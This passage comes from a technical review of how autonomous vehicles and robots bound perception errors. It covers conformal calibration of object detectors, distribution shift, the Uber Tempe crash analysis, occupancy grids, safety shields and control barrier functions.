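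To see why this works, suppose the software could set the threshold from all 2,501 images, including the new one. That threshold would treat every image alike, so the usual argument would apply. The new image's loss lies between 0 and 1, so this ideal threshold lies between the optimistic and cautious ones. The optimistic threshold keeps fewer boxes, which leaves more for the margins to cover, so margins calibrated at that threshold are at least as large as the ideal one requires. The cautious threshold keeps at least as many boxes as the ideal one, which can only reduce the loss.

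The second step has no solution if so many images lack a box that losses would exceed the allowed rate even with the largest margin. To prevent this, the first step also counts the box and class losses that would remain with the largest possible margins and class sets. The allowed rate for each later task must exceed the rate for the threshold by at least 1/(n + 1). For example, rates of 2% for the threshold and 5% each for boxes and classes satisfy this rule, and the two later rates add up to a joint limit of 10%.

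The proof assumes that extra boxes never raise the loss, but they sometimes do. The software compares each real object with its nearest box, and a new low-scoring box may count as nearest because its class fits, even though it covers the object badly. Andéol and colleagues therefore replace each loss with the highest value it takes at that threshold or any lower one. This preserves the guarantee but makes the margins somewhat larger.

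### The COCO results

Andéol and colleagues calibrated SeqCRC on 2,500 COCO images and tested it on another 2,500, with the allowed rates given above. In the best settings for each component, the joint loss of the detector DETR was between 8.3% and 10.0%, within the 10% limit. The size of the boxes and class sets depended heavily on how the software measured which box was nearest to an object:

| Nearest box judged by | Boxes kept per image | Average stretch | Average number of classes |
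|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 26.4 | 1.06 | 44.3 |
| Class | 26.4 | 15.2 | 1.0 |
| A mixture | 26.4 | 1.4 | 8.7 |

Judging by position gave tight boxes, but the class sets contained more than half of COCO's 80 classes, too many to tell a pedestrian from a lorry. Judging by class gave smaller class sets but looser boxes. The mixture is the most usable of the three, but a set of nearly nine classes could still force a car to allow for very different behaviour. The stretch of 1.06 also comes from the weaker guarantee on the covered area. Requiring the boxes to contain whole objects raised the best stretch to 1.58.

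A software fault probably affected the published results for a second detector, YOLOv8x. Taylor and colleagues reran four of its configurations with the official code and got nearly the same number of boxes but different margins. In one configuration, the stretch was 1.24, compared with the published 4.54. They traced the difference to code that misplaced boxes when it processed images of different sizes together. Processing eight images at a time raised the stretch to 4.70, although they tested this on only 300 calibration and 300 test images.

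The guarantee held with or without the fault because calibration measured the misplaced boxes along with the detector's own errors and enlarged the margins to match. It would no longer hold if engineers calibrated on images processed one at a time and the vehicle then processed several together, because a change in software settings, like fog, can break exchangeability.

SeqCRC's rule for the threshold also counts boxes without checking where they are, so three boxes around lamp posts are enough for an image with three pedestrians. The box margins then have to make up for the misplaced boxes, as they did for missed railway signals. SeqCRC does not limit false alarms either. Andéol and colleagues tried to add such a limit, but their method generally failed because the share of false alarms can rise or fall as the threshold drops.

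### What fewer misses cost

Taylor and colleagues set the threshold using a stricter loss, the share of real objects without a matching box. A box matched an object if their IoU was at least 0.5 and the box had the right broad class, such as vehicle or person. The separate thresholds for fog, rain, snow and sand kept misses within the 20% limit but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

Even this generous limit on the miss rate is close to the lowest possible. When the software kept every box that scored at least 0.001, between 11% and 18% of objects still had no matching box. Changing the threshold cannot reduce the miss rate below that level, however many false alarms the vehicle tolerates. Reducing it further would take a better detector, more image detail or another sensor.

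False alarms also affect safety indirectly, because developers add delays and filters to suppress them. Uber had done this in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018.

### An object seen and reclassified

The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was crossing a four-lane road in the dark, away from any crosswalk, and pushing a bicycle. The car was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h). The software kept changing its classification:

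| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | Unknown | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternating between vehicle and unknown | Alternating between stationary and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
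| 1.5 | Unknown | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Whenever the software changed its classification of the woman crossing the road, it dropped her earlier positions from its prediction. It assumed that unknown objects were stationary and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would follow that lane. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because it was not designed to consider people crossing outside a crosswalk. Four seconds of positions showed her moving steadily across the road, but no prediction used all of them.

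The car had enough room to stop. At 3.9 seconds before impact, it was 74 m away and needed about 42 m to stop from its speed at the time. That distance assumes Uber's limits on automatic braking, which were a deceleration of 7 m/s² and a rate of change of 5 m/s³. The car could also have slowed gently while the classification was still uncertain.

By 1.2 seconds before impact, the car could no longer avoid her within those limits. The software then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had added to prevent false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary manoeuvres. After the delay, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car only gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard merely to reduce the force of a collision. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h).

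The sensors detected the pedestrian and the software tracked her until the crash, so a missed-detection rate would not count this failure. A wider box around her current position would have helped little while the software predicted that she would stay still or move along the next lane. Czarnecki's approach of planning for every credible class, described earlier, addresses part of the problem, but it would work only if the credible set for an unknown object included a person walking across the road. Uber later changed the software so that it keeps an object's history when the classification changes.

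### Calibrated by day, driven at night

Taylor and colleagues also tested a threshold under conditions different from those used to calibrate it. They set the threshold on clear daytime images from BDD100K, again allowing the detector to miss up to 20% of objects. At night it missed 28% to 36%. Recalibrating on night images brought the miss rate back within the limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

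The guarantee weakens gradually as the conditions diverge. The total-variation distance between two distributions is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. If the calibration cases come from a distribution P, the new case comes from Q, and the loss lies between 0 and B, then

expected loss ≤ α + B × TV(P, Q).

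Suppose 5% of driving takes place in snow, which the calibration set lacks, and the rest matches that set. The distance between the calibration and driving distributions is then at most 0.05, so if the allowed miss rate is 20%, the actual rate can rise to at most 25% on average. But the detector could still miss every object in the snow.

The formula gives no useful limit for a car that switches entirely from day to night driving. Almost any photograph shows whether it was taken by day or night, so the distance is close to 1 and the formula allows a miss rate of up to 100%. The measured miss rates of 28% to 36% show only that the distance is at least 0.08 to 0.16.

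Engineers can rarely calculate the distance, because it depends on the joint distribution of images and true labels, and a vehicle in service collects images without labels. Even with labels, no practical number of samples could describe a distribution as complex as that of road scenes. Weather records can help with known changes such as snow, but not with changes nobody has listed, such as a new kind of vehicle or a scratched lens.

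### Adjusting the calibration

Calibrating separately for each condition is the most direct remedy, but at night it produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image, or at least 430 false boxes a second at ten images a second. A tracker could discard boxes that appear only once, but the car would still need a way to determine which of the persistent ones justify braking. Separate calibration also requires knowing which condition applies. A clock can identify night, but fog is harder to recognise.

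Taylor and colleagues therefore propose choosing the price of a miss instead of the miss rate. If avoiding one miss is worth k false alarms, and a box has a probability p of being real, then keeping it costs 1 − p on average and discarding it costs k × p. The software should keep the box if

p ≥ 1 / (1 + k).

If a miss counts as 10 times as bad as a false alarm (k = 10), the detector keeps every box with at least a 9.1% chance of being real. The F1 score, a common measure of detection quality, corresponds to a k of only about 1.8, which seems far too low for a pedestrian in the road. With k fixed, using a separate threshold for each kind of weather changed the weighted total of misses and false alarms by no more than 3%. Recalibrating for each condition therefore mostly trades false alarms for misses and does not make the detector better at telling objects from background.

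They trained a model on 21,831 road images to estimate p for each box. The estimates were close to reality on other BDD100K images, but in the fog photographs about 17% of the boxes near the 9.1% cut-off were real. The software would therefore discard some boxes worth keeping, which is the same weakness in unfamiliar conditions. The method does not yet guarantee a miss rate, but the group plans to add such a guarantee.

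Weighting keeps all the calibration cases but gives less influence to those unlike the present conditions. With weights w₁ to w_n between 0 and 1, the rule for choosing a margin or threshold becomes

[w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + w_nL_n + B] / (w₁ + w₂ + … + w_n + 1) ≤ α.

Suppose 50 of 1,000 calibration images show fog. In fog, the software might give those 50 a weight of 1 and the others 0.01. The weights add up to 59.5, so the smallest loss rate the method can guarantee, for a loss of at most 1, rises from 0.1% to 1.7%. Taylor and colleagues cite a test by Farinhas and colleagues on simulated data with sudden changes, in which weighting reduced the miss rate from 24.6% to 19.6% against a target of 20%. The guarantee still includes a penalty for the unknown distance between the distributions, so engineers must choose the weights by judgement.

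Online adjustment changes the margin while the vehicle drives. The software starts with an allowed failure rate α, and keeps a working rate a_t that sets the current margin. After each case it updates

a_{t+1} = a_t + γ(α − e_t),

where e_t is 1 if the margin failed and 0 if it held, and γ is a small step size. With α = 0.1 and γ = 0.01, each failure lowers the working rate by 0.009, which widens the margin, and each success raises it by 0.001. Twelve failures in a row take the working rate from 0.1 to below zero, at which point the margin becomes infinite and the vehicle has to stop.

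Summing the updates over T cases shows that the failure rate equals α + (a₁ − a_{T+1}) / (γT). The working rate cannot fall below −γ, because once it drops below zero the margin is infinite and cannot fail. With these values, the failure rate over 1,100 cases is at most 11%, however conditions change. This guarantee covers only the average over the drive, so the failures may all occur in the first seconds after the car enters a fog bank, when the driver or planner most needs the margin.

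The method also needs feedback soon afterwards on whether each margin was wide enough. This is sometimes possible for distance, since a car can compare its estimate at 80 m with a more accurate one at 20 m. It is usually not possible for missed objects because, as Taylor and colleagues point out, a miss leaves no record while the vehicle is driving. If the detector finds a pedestrian late, the software can identify the earlier misses, but if it never finds the pedestrian, the software records no failure and may narrow its margins.

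### Recognising unfamiliar conditions

A vehicle can also check whether its sensors can handle the current conditions, and slow down or hand over to a person if they can't. Tesla uses such a check in Full Self-Driving (FSD), a driver-assistance system that relies on cameras and requires the driver to stay attentive. In March 2026 NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, escalated an investigation into 3.2 million cars because of concerns about that check, according to Malay Mail's *US widens Tesla FSD probe to 3.2 million vehicles after nine crashes* (2026). The regulator had reports of nine crashes, one of them fatal, that might be linked to the problem, and was examining six more.

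In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's FSD system did not detect common conditions such as glare and dust, or did not warn the driver until immediately before the crash. It also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla's analysis found that an updated check might have affected three of the nine incidents. Limits in Tesla's data and labelling could have led to under-reporting of crashes, according to the regulator's text quoted in Jalopnik's *NHTSA Steps Up Investigation Into Tesla FSD In Low Visibility Conditions*.

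A check that uses the same cameras as the detector can fail for the same reason. Glare may hide both the car ahead and the evidence that something is hidden. Engineers also have to set the check's threshold without examples of every unfamiliar condition. A threshold that triggers early would cause frequent handovers, while one that triggers late would leave the driver too little time.

People are not a dependable fallback either. In Tempe, the operator was supposed to watch the road and intervene, but she looked down from about 6 seconds until 1 second before the impact and began to steer only 0.02 seconds before it. A driverless train may have nobody on board to take over, so it must be able to respond safely on its own, such as by slowing or stopping. The section on how the controller uses the envelope covers controllers that widen their margins on unfamiliar input.

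### Treating unseen space as occupied

Another approach starts from the parts of the road that the sensors have shown to be clear, instead of from a list of detected objects. The software divides the surroundings into small cells and marks a cell as free only if it has positive evidence, such as laser pulses passing through it. Every other cell counts as occupied, so the software treats the space a lorry takes up as blocked even if no detector recognises the lorry.

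The vehicle must be able to stop within the distance it has found clear. With Hasuo's example values of a 0.3 s response time and 4 m/s² braking, a clear view of 40 m allows about 60 km/h. If fog reduces the view to 20 m, the limit falls to about 41 km/h. The vehicle does not have to identify the fog, because the shorter clear distance already lowers the limit. Hidden space may also contain something about to move, such as a child behind a parked van, so the planner needs assumptions about how fast it could emerge.

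The same rule would severely limit train speeds. A train whose sensors could confirm 250 m of clear track and that could brake at 0.7 m/s² could travel at no more than about 67 km/h, even with no reaction delay. Fast trains can therefore run only because signalling, fencing and other measures keep the track clear beyond sensor range.

*Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots* (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) describes a walking robot that uses a grid of this kind. An AI model labels areas in camera images as unsafe, such as the floor around a wet-floor sign. The software counts the safe and unsafe observations in each 20 cm cell and lets the robot enter only if at least half of them are safe. In some runs, errors in measured depth added false obstacles to the grid and blocked safe routes.

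An occupancy grid can also miss an object, by marking a cell as free when something is in it. A network that fills in the grid from camera images can make this mistake. The grid's advantage is that a lack of evidence makes the vehicle more careful, whereas the road looks clear when an object detector detects nothing.

Software can also try to reconstruct what is missing from an object list. *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) takes a scene in which perception has failed and generates a plausible version of it, for example by restoring a missed obstacle. The paper tests this method on 100 hand-designed driving scenarios. Such risk estimates can only be as good as the generated scenes.

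### A second channel

A second, independent sensor can detect objects the first one misses. If a camera misses 20% of objects and a radar misses 5%, and the misses are independent, together they miss only 1%. But if 3% of objects are undetectable by both sensors, such as small objects lying on the road, the joint miss rate is at least 3%. A system that responds when either sensor detects an object also responds to the false alarms of both.

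The Tempe car had lidar, radar and cameras, but they all fed a single process that classified objects and predicted their paths, so a mistake in that process could cancel the benefit of all three. Volvo, the car's manufacturer, had fitted emergency braking that detected and judged obstacles separately, but Uber's design switched it off whenever Uber's software was driving. The companies considered the two systems incompatible because their radars shared frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between two sets of commands.

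Volvo simulated what its system would have done in 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly and that she walked at a constant speed in a straight line, so real results might have been worse. Even so, the NTSB concluded that switching the system off without fully replacing it had removed a layer of safety. Uber later made the system available during automated driving.

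The second channel is most useful if it fails under different conditions from the first. Fog, dust and glare affect radar much less than cameras, as Jalopnik points out in criticising Tesla's decision to stop using radar. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, had argued that its cameras had become so good that radar added more noise than information. The section on evidence discusses how far developers can count redundancy as evidence of safety.

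### Do repeated looks help?

A vehicle approaching an obstacle usually sees it many times, so one miss seldom matters. Engineers can therefore calculate a small crash probability even from a modest detection rate, but the result depends on how the misses are related to each other. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) works through the stopped-car case from the first section. The vehicle has the stopped car in view for at most 55 frames, and a crash requires at least 14 missed frames.

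A lidar detector tested on KITTI missed the car ahead in 5.2% of 1,479 ordinary frames and 4.5% of 67 frames from crowded scenes. To allow for chance, the analysis uses the upper ends of the 99% confidence ranges for these rates, 6.7% and 11.0%. At those rates, if every miss is independent, the probability of 14 or more misses in 55 frames is about 1 in 87,000 in ordinary scenes and 1 in 490 in crowded ones. Weighted by how common each type of scene is, the probability is about 1 in 10,000 per approach.

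Crowded scenes make up about 4% of the data but account for almost 90% of that risk, largely because 67 frames are too few to measure the rate well. The paper also assumes one stopped car for every 500 m of driving and that every sequence of 14 misses causes a crash. Under these cautious assumptions, its bound is about one crash in 126 hours of driving, far from any acceptable safety target.

Assuming that the detector's misses are independent from frame to frame lowers the estimate. Salay and his co-authors accept this assumption for typical cars but not for unusual ones, because a detector that misses an unusual car once will probably keep missing it. If one stopped car in 1,000 looks so unusual that the detector never finds it, the crash probability is at least 1 in 1,000, ten times their total. Independence is more plausible for misses caused by rain, which may disturb each frame separately.

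*Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) found a similar effect in simulations of one vehicle following another. Detecting the other vehicle more often reduced collisions only until the detector found it about 75% of the time. Beyond that, more detections made no difference, and the longest gap between detections, which an average miss rate does not measure, mattered much more.

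Ravichandran and colleagues adjust for the dependence in two ways. They set aside a third of the total allowed risk for situations in which the AI model never detects the hazard. For the remaining situations, they assume a lower detection rate than they measured and multiply the miss probabilities of successive looks. Their method guarantees that at least 90% of the robot's journeys are safe. In simulated tasks designed to lead the robot into a hazard, it avoided the hazard 93.3% of the time.

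The guarantee holds only if situations in which the model always fails are no more common than the share of risk reserved for them allows, and nobody has measured how common they are. The number of looks required also limits the robot's speed. The model takes 4.1 s per image and the guarantee starts from a safe radius of 4 m, so a robot moving at 1 m/s would get about one look before it crossed that distance. To get three, it would have to slow to about 0.3 m/s. In some simulated failures, the model recognised the hazard on a later look, but the robot had already entered the unsafe area.

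## How the controller uses the envelope

PURSS, the extension of RSS described earlier, lets a car take an action only if it is safe for every credible estimate of the scene. Any controller that receives a set of possible states can follow the same rule. When a train brakes or a car keeps its distance, one end of the interval is clearly the worst case, so the controller can plan for that end alone. Steering has no single worst end, because a vehicle that may be too far left or too far right has to turn right in one case and left in the other.

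### Shields

A shield is software that checks each action a controller proposes and blocks the unsafe ones. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) describes one for an aircraft that uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A neural network sorts each image into one of 15 states, which combine five ranges of sideways position with three of heading. At each step the controller commands the aircraft to go straight, left or right, but wind or a steering fault sometimes sends it in a different direction.

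They built the shield in three steps:

1. Assume perfect perception. For each state and action, calculate the probability that the aircraft will leave the taxiway or turn too far within the next few steps, even if it makes the best choices afterwards. Allow the action if this probability is at most λ, for example 0.1.
2. Use conformal prediction to turn the network's single answer into a set of states that contains the true one with a chosen probability, such as 99%.
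3. During operation, allow only the actions that the first step allows for every state in the set.

If the set contains "left edge" and "centre", and the first step allows only a right turn at the left edge but any action in the centre, the aircraft may turn right. If the set contains "left edge" and "right edge", the two states require opposite turns, so the shield allows no action. Scarbro and colleagues call the aircraft "stuck" in that case.

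The proven limit on risk over a whole run assumes perfect perception. If the aircraft starts in a safe state and never gets stuck, the probability of failure within n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 0.1 and 30 steps, that limit is 96%, which is almost no guarantee. Lowering it to 1% over the same 30 steps would require a λ of about 0.0003.

With imperfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues wanted a guarantee that at each step, with the chosen probability, every action the shield allows is also acceptable in the aircraft's true state. Conformal prediction would provide this guarantee if the calibration images resembled those the aircraft sees in operation. But the calibration images came from a simulated robot at random positions on a taxiway, and the shield changes where the aircraft goes and therefore which images it sees. They suggest running the shielded aircraft in simulation,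 recalibrating on the new images and repeating, but they left this procedure and both guarantees for later work.

Raising the confidence level from 95% to 99% or 99.5% enlarged the sets, so the aircraft failed less often but got stuck more often. Compared with a shield that treated the network's single prediction as correct, it completed more runs at 95% and fewer at the higher levels.

In *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, Scarbro and Mangal (2026) retested the conformal shield over 200 simulated runs of 20 steps. At the setting with the fewest failures, 12.5% of runs failed and 85.5% got stuck, so only 2% finished. At the setting with the most completed runs, 25% finished and nearly all the rest failed.

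Their own shield combines successive observations into a range for the probability of each state. It allows an action only if the probability that the action is acceptable is at least β everywhere within those ranges. In their worked example, the probability of state 1 starts between 0.4 and 0.6. The network then gives an answer that it gives 70–90% of the time in state 1 and 20–40% of the time in state 2, which moves the probability of state 1 to between 0.54 and 0.87. An action that is safe only in state 1 would pass if β is 0.5, but not if β is 0.6.

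How often the network gives each answer in each state does not depend on where the controller steers, so the shield does not undermine its own calibration, though fog can still change these rates. In the taxiing test, this shield's safest setting failed in 32% of runs, got stuck in 46% and completed 22%, which is a better balance but still far from usable. Better perception helped much more than a better shield. On a balancing task where the network's answers almost identified the true state, every shield completed 97–99% of runs at its best setting and never got stuck.

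### Barrier functions

Shields of this kind need a short list of states and actions. Controllers for continuous motion often use a control barrier function instead. This is a function h of the vehicle's state that is positive when the vehicle is safe and zero at the edge of safety. The controller may choose only actions for which

rate of change of h ≥ −κ × h,

where κ is a positive constant. The vehicle may approach the edge, but ever more slowly as it gets closer, so it never crosses it.

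Suppose h is the distance d to a point that a vehicle must not pass. Since d decreases at the vehicle's speed v, the condition becomes v ≤ κd. With κ = 0.2 per second, the vehicle may travel at up to 8 m/s when it is 40 m away and up to 2 m/s when it is 10 m away. If the planner outputs 10 m/s at 40 m, a safety filter reduces this to 8 m/s, the nearest permitted value. This example assumes that speed can change instantly. A real car's speed cannot, so h would also have to depend on speed.

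The condition needs the true state, and the controller has only an estimate. Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, therefore require the action to be safe in every state consistent with the estimate. Checking every state would take too long, so they tighten the condition by an amount proportional to the largest possible error ε:

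rate of change of h − ε × (L₁ + L₂ + L₃ × |u|) ≥ −κ × h,

with everything calculated at the estimated state. The size of the control input is |u|. The constants L₁, L₂ and L₃ limit how fast three quantities can vary from one state to a nearby one: the change in h without any control, the term κh, and the effect of the control on h. The last term makes large inputs harder to justify, because a hard swerve may have an unexpected effect if the vehicle is not where the software places it.

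In the example, L₁ and L₃ are zero and L₂ equals κ, so the condition becomes v ≤ κ(d − ε). If the estimated distance is 40 m and the error is at most 4 m, the speed limit falls from 8 m/s to 7.2 m/s, the limit for a true distance of 36 m.

Unlike the shields' guarantees, this one involves no probability. The vehicle stays safe as long as the error stays within ε. Engineers can also run the calculation in reverse to find, for each state, the largest error that still leaves a safe action. This gives the perception team a target that varies with the situation.

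Dean and colleagues tested the method on a simulated Segway that estimated its tilt from camera images, using a model trained on 800 images. The Segway left its safe range with an ordinary barrier function but stayed inside it with the tightened condition. The largest error in the safe run was 0.201, slightly more than the assumed limit of 0.2, so the proof did not strictly apply to that run. They also estimated the constants L by sampling, which can miss the worst case.

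### Widening the bound on unfamiliar input

A fixed ε fails when the input is unlike the training data. In ATOM-CBF, Yun and Azizan replace it with a margin that grows with the network's uncertainty score. They multiply the score by the largest ratio of error to score in the calibration data. Ries and colleagues scaled their box margins similarly, but used a ratio chosen from the ranking.

The test used a simulated one-tenth-scale racing car that had to pass an obstacle using lidar. The network was trained on circular obstacles with a radius of up to 0.5 m, then tested on squares, triangles and stars with sides of 1.5–2 m. Two methods supplied the uncertainty score: SCOD, which measures how much an input differs from a single network's training data, and disagreement within an ensemble of networks. Each row covers 1,000 runs.

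| Safety filter | Reached the goal | Deadlocked | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| No margin | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Margin from SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Margin from an ensemble | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

The SCOD margin contained the obstacle's true distance only 21% of the time and its true direction 54% of the time. It prevented collisions by pushing the car onto a wider path, not by being a reliable envelope. The test had one stationary obstacle of known size, and in a busier scene a margin that is wrong so often might not prevent collisions. The ensemble's margin almost always contained the true direction, but the car usually failed to get past the obstacle.

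A second test used a simulated four-legged robot in dense fog, with a controller designed to steer it towards an obstacle. The collision rate fell from 97% to zero in 100 runs. The robot had no goal to reach, so the test could not measure how often the margin would have stopped it from doing useful work.

Both results depend on the uncertainty score rising when the network is wrong. The ensemble from the first section that wrongly agreed no stop sign was present would have produced a small margin.

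### Correcting the estimate

Another option is to keep the existing controller and change the estimate it receives. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, trained a second network on about 5,000 pairs of camera-based estimates and true states from simulated driving in varied weather. Given an estimate, this network returns a sample of the true states that could have produced it. The software passes the riskiest of these to the controller. If the camera system reports a car 40 m ahead and the sampled distances range from 31 m to 44 m, the controller acts as if the gap were 31 m.

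The method's safety proof requires that the set contain the true state and that any action that is safe in the riskiest state also be safe in the others. The second condition is reasonable for following distance, since braking for a car at 31 m is also safe if the car is at 44 m, but it can fail for steering. If a car may be 0.3 m left or 0.4 m right of the lane centre, the riskiest state is 0.4 m right, so the controller would steer left, which is wrong if the car is on the left. A shield would detect the conflict because it checks every state.

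Miao and colleagues tested 54 driving scenarios, which combined three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three steering controllers. With true states instead of camera estimates, the car completed all 54 safely. With camera estimates, it completed the nine in clear weather but left its lane or hit the car ahead in all 45 in bad weather. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe and lengthened the corrected journeys by 2.8% on average.

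In the other 12, the set had at some point failed to contain the true state. On separate test data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time, so at ten estimates a second it would be wrong almost once a second. Nine of the 12 failures involved the same steering controller, while another controller had none on the same roads in the same weather. Whether a wrong set leads to a crash therefore depends heavily on the controller.

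### From one frame to a whole trip

A guarantee for each frame provides only a weak guarantee for a whole trip. If a margin fails in 0.1% of frames and the car processes 10 frames a second, the expected number of failures is 36 an hour. If the failures are independent, the probability of at least one within a minute is 45%.

Scarbro and Mangal's bound for a whole run decays in the same way. If an action that the shield allows is acceptable with probability β, and an acceptable action keeps the vehicle safe for one more step with probability γ, then a run of H steps is safe with probability at least (βγ)ᴴ. With β = 0.95 and γ = 1, the bound is 36% over 20 steps. Raising it to 99% would require β = 0.9995.

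Correlation between frames groups the failures together but leaves the expected number at 36. If they come in blocks of 100 frames, the car has one episode every 2.8 hours on average, and about 70% of hours have none. Each episode is more dangerous, because a tracker can smooth over one bad frame, but a car at 20 m/s travels 200 m during a 10-second block. If engineers do not know the correlation, they can only bound the probability of at least one failure in a trip between the rate for one frame and that rate multiplied by the number of frames. For the hour-long trip, the range is 0.1% to 100%.

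One way to guarantee a margin for a whole trip is to divide the allowed risk among its frames. Limiting the risk to 0.1% an hour would allow one failure in 36 million frames, and conformal prediction would need about 36 million calibration frames to set the margin. A better way is to treat each trip as a single calibration case and score it by its largest error. With 999 hour-long trips, the largest score gives a margin with a 99.9% probability of holding throughout a new trip. This takes as much driving, since 999 hours also contain about 36 million frames, but errors within a trip can be related in any way because only the trips have to be exchangeable.

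*Conformal Constraint Tightening for Chance-Constrained Motion Planning with Unknown Dynamics* (2026) uses one margin of this kind for planning, enlarging the obstacles and shrinking the goal by that amount. If a sequence of control inputs then works for a simple model of the vehicle, the entire sequence also works for the real vehicle with probability at least 1 − α. But a car that replans several times a second starts a new sequence each time, so the risk accumulates from plan to plan.

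### Margins that depend on the state

A single margin for a whole trip has to cover the worst moment, so it is wider than necessary the rest of the time. In *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025) reduce this excess by dividing the possible states into regions, such as the approach to a corner and the straight after it. For each calibration run, they record the largest perception error in each region the vehicle visits. They then rank these errors across runs to set a separate margin for each region.

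If the allowed failure rate for the whole run is 5%, the rates for the regions must add up to 5%. A search program chooses the region boundaries and can give more of the allowed rate to regions with large errors, where a higher rate shortens the margin most. Dividing the rate among regions also requires less data than dividing it among steps. For a run of 90 steps, equal shares require at least 1,799 calibration runs when divided among the steps, but 139 when divided among seven regions.

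Before the vehicle runs, a second program uses the margins to calculate every state the vehicle could reach and checks that all of them are safe. Geng and colleagues first applied this to a simulated car that has to build up momentum to climb a hill and locates itself from blurred images. With seven regions, the widths of the reachable intervals added up to 4.36 over 90 steps, compared with 5.51 for the best version of a method whose margins vary with time. In 95.2% of 2,000 test runs, the margins held for the whole run.

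Their other example was a tenth-scale racing car that uses lidar to take a corner, where most of its perception errors occur. They proved that the car would stay at least 21 cm from the walls, only 1 cm more than with margins that vary with time. The calculation took more than 200 hours for 5 seconds of driving. Merging similar cases more aggressively cut this to 49 hours, but the proven clearance fell to 9 cm.

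Both proofs apply to one controller and a small set of starting positions. A new controller would take the vehicle through different states and could change the errors, so engineers would have to collect new calibration runs. The proofs also allow failure in one run in 20.

### Freezing and needless braking

A stationary vehicle rarely hits anything, so a low collision rate is good evidence only alongside the share of journeys completed. Small changes in calibration can greatly affect that share. When Yun and Azizan loosened their filter for unusual uncertainty scores until it removed almost nothing, the distance ratio rose by a factor of 2.3 and the share of runs ending in deadlock rose from 3.9% to 71.7%. The narrower margin had already prevented every collision, so the extra width did not measurably improve safety.

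*The Irrational Machine* (2025) describes a related failure in which a robot stays in the area it has mapped even though its task requires it to leave. This happens when the penalty for uncertainty is too high, or when collision margins grow in unmapped space. The robot then never collects the observations that would reduce its uncertainty. Suggested remedies include rewarding the robot for gaining information and making it commit to a step into new territory once it has started.

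On a road, stopping for no reason also endangers the people behind. Suppose two cars travel at 20 m/s, 20 m apart, and the second driver takes 1.5 s to react and then brakes as hard as the first. The gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by 1.5 s, so a needless slowdown of 2 m/s shortens it by 3 m. On the drive that Kaul and colleagues analysed, a phantom object would have caused a slowdown of 7.2 m/s, which would shorten the gap by about 11 m. A full stop would shorten it by 30 m, which is more than the gap. At 7 m/s² of braking, the second car would hit the first at a closing speed of about 38 km/h.

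An envelope that widens suddenly can cause this kind of braking. In the barrier example, if fog raised the possible error from 4 m to 20 m between two frames, the permitted speed would drop from 7.2 m/s to 4 m/s at once. Slowing down as soon as the uncertainty starts to rise makes the same reduction more gradual. None of the simulations in this section included a vehicle behind the one under control, so their collision rates leave out the risk of being hit from behind.

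### When no action is safe

A shield may allow no action because the vehicle is in danger, or because its envelope is so wide that it includes states requiring conflicting actions. The barrier condition has the same problem. If the estimated distance is 3 m and the error may be 4 m, the condition requires the vehicle to reverse, although it may have 7 m left.

It is best to avoid such situations by keeping a fallback available, so the controller takes an action only if it could still stop safely afterwards from every state in the set. RSS does this by requiring the car to start its proper response while the safe distance still holds. Looking further ahead can also help. In one example with perfect perception, Scarbro and colleagues found that either a longer lookahead or a different λ was enough to keep the vehicle from ever getting stuck.

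If the envelope is too large, the controller can try to shrink it. In *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026), a simulated robot is too uncertain of its position to pass between two obstacles, so it first detours to a place where it can measure its position better. In another task, it moves slowly until its uncertainty falls and then speeds up. Finding the best route in the first task took 83 s, but finding a workable one took 2.1 s. A car in traffic can rarely make a detour, but slowing down gives it more sensor frames before it reaches the hazard and shortens its stopping distance.

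When it cannot wait, the controller has to choose the least dangerous action. Scarbro and colleagues rank the allowed actions by their highest probability of failure across the set, and a controller could rank blocked actions in the same way. Barrier methods usually let the software break the condition with a large penalty, as in the work of Dean and colleagues and of Yun and Azizan. Dean and colleagues note that the relaxed controller does not necessarily keep the vehicle safe. *A Closed-Form Dual-Barrier CBF Safety Filter for Holonomic Robots* (2026) relaxes two conflicting conditions by the same amount when a drone is caught between an obstacle and unexplored space. A designer might prefer to reduce the margin to the unexplored space, which may be empty, more than the margin to a known wall. Engineers should also record every relaxation as a moment without a guarantee, or the vehicle's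 statistics will suggest more safety than its safety case supports.

Some systems switch to a separate fallback controller before they run out of safe actions. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) calibrates this switch for a robot that must not spill a bottle, using recorded runs that ended in a spill, so that the software accepts at most a fraction α of the action sequences that would cause a spill. This limits missed alarms but not false alarms, so the fallback may take over often.

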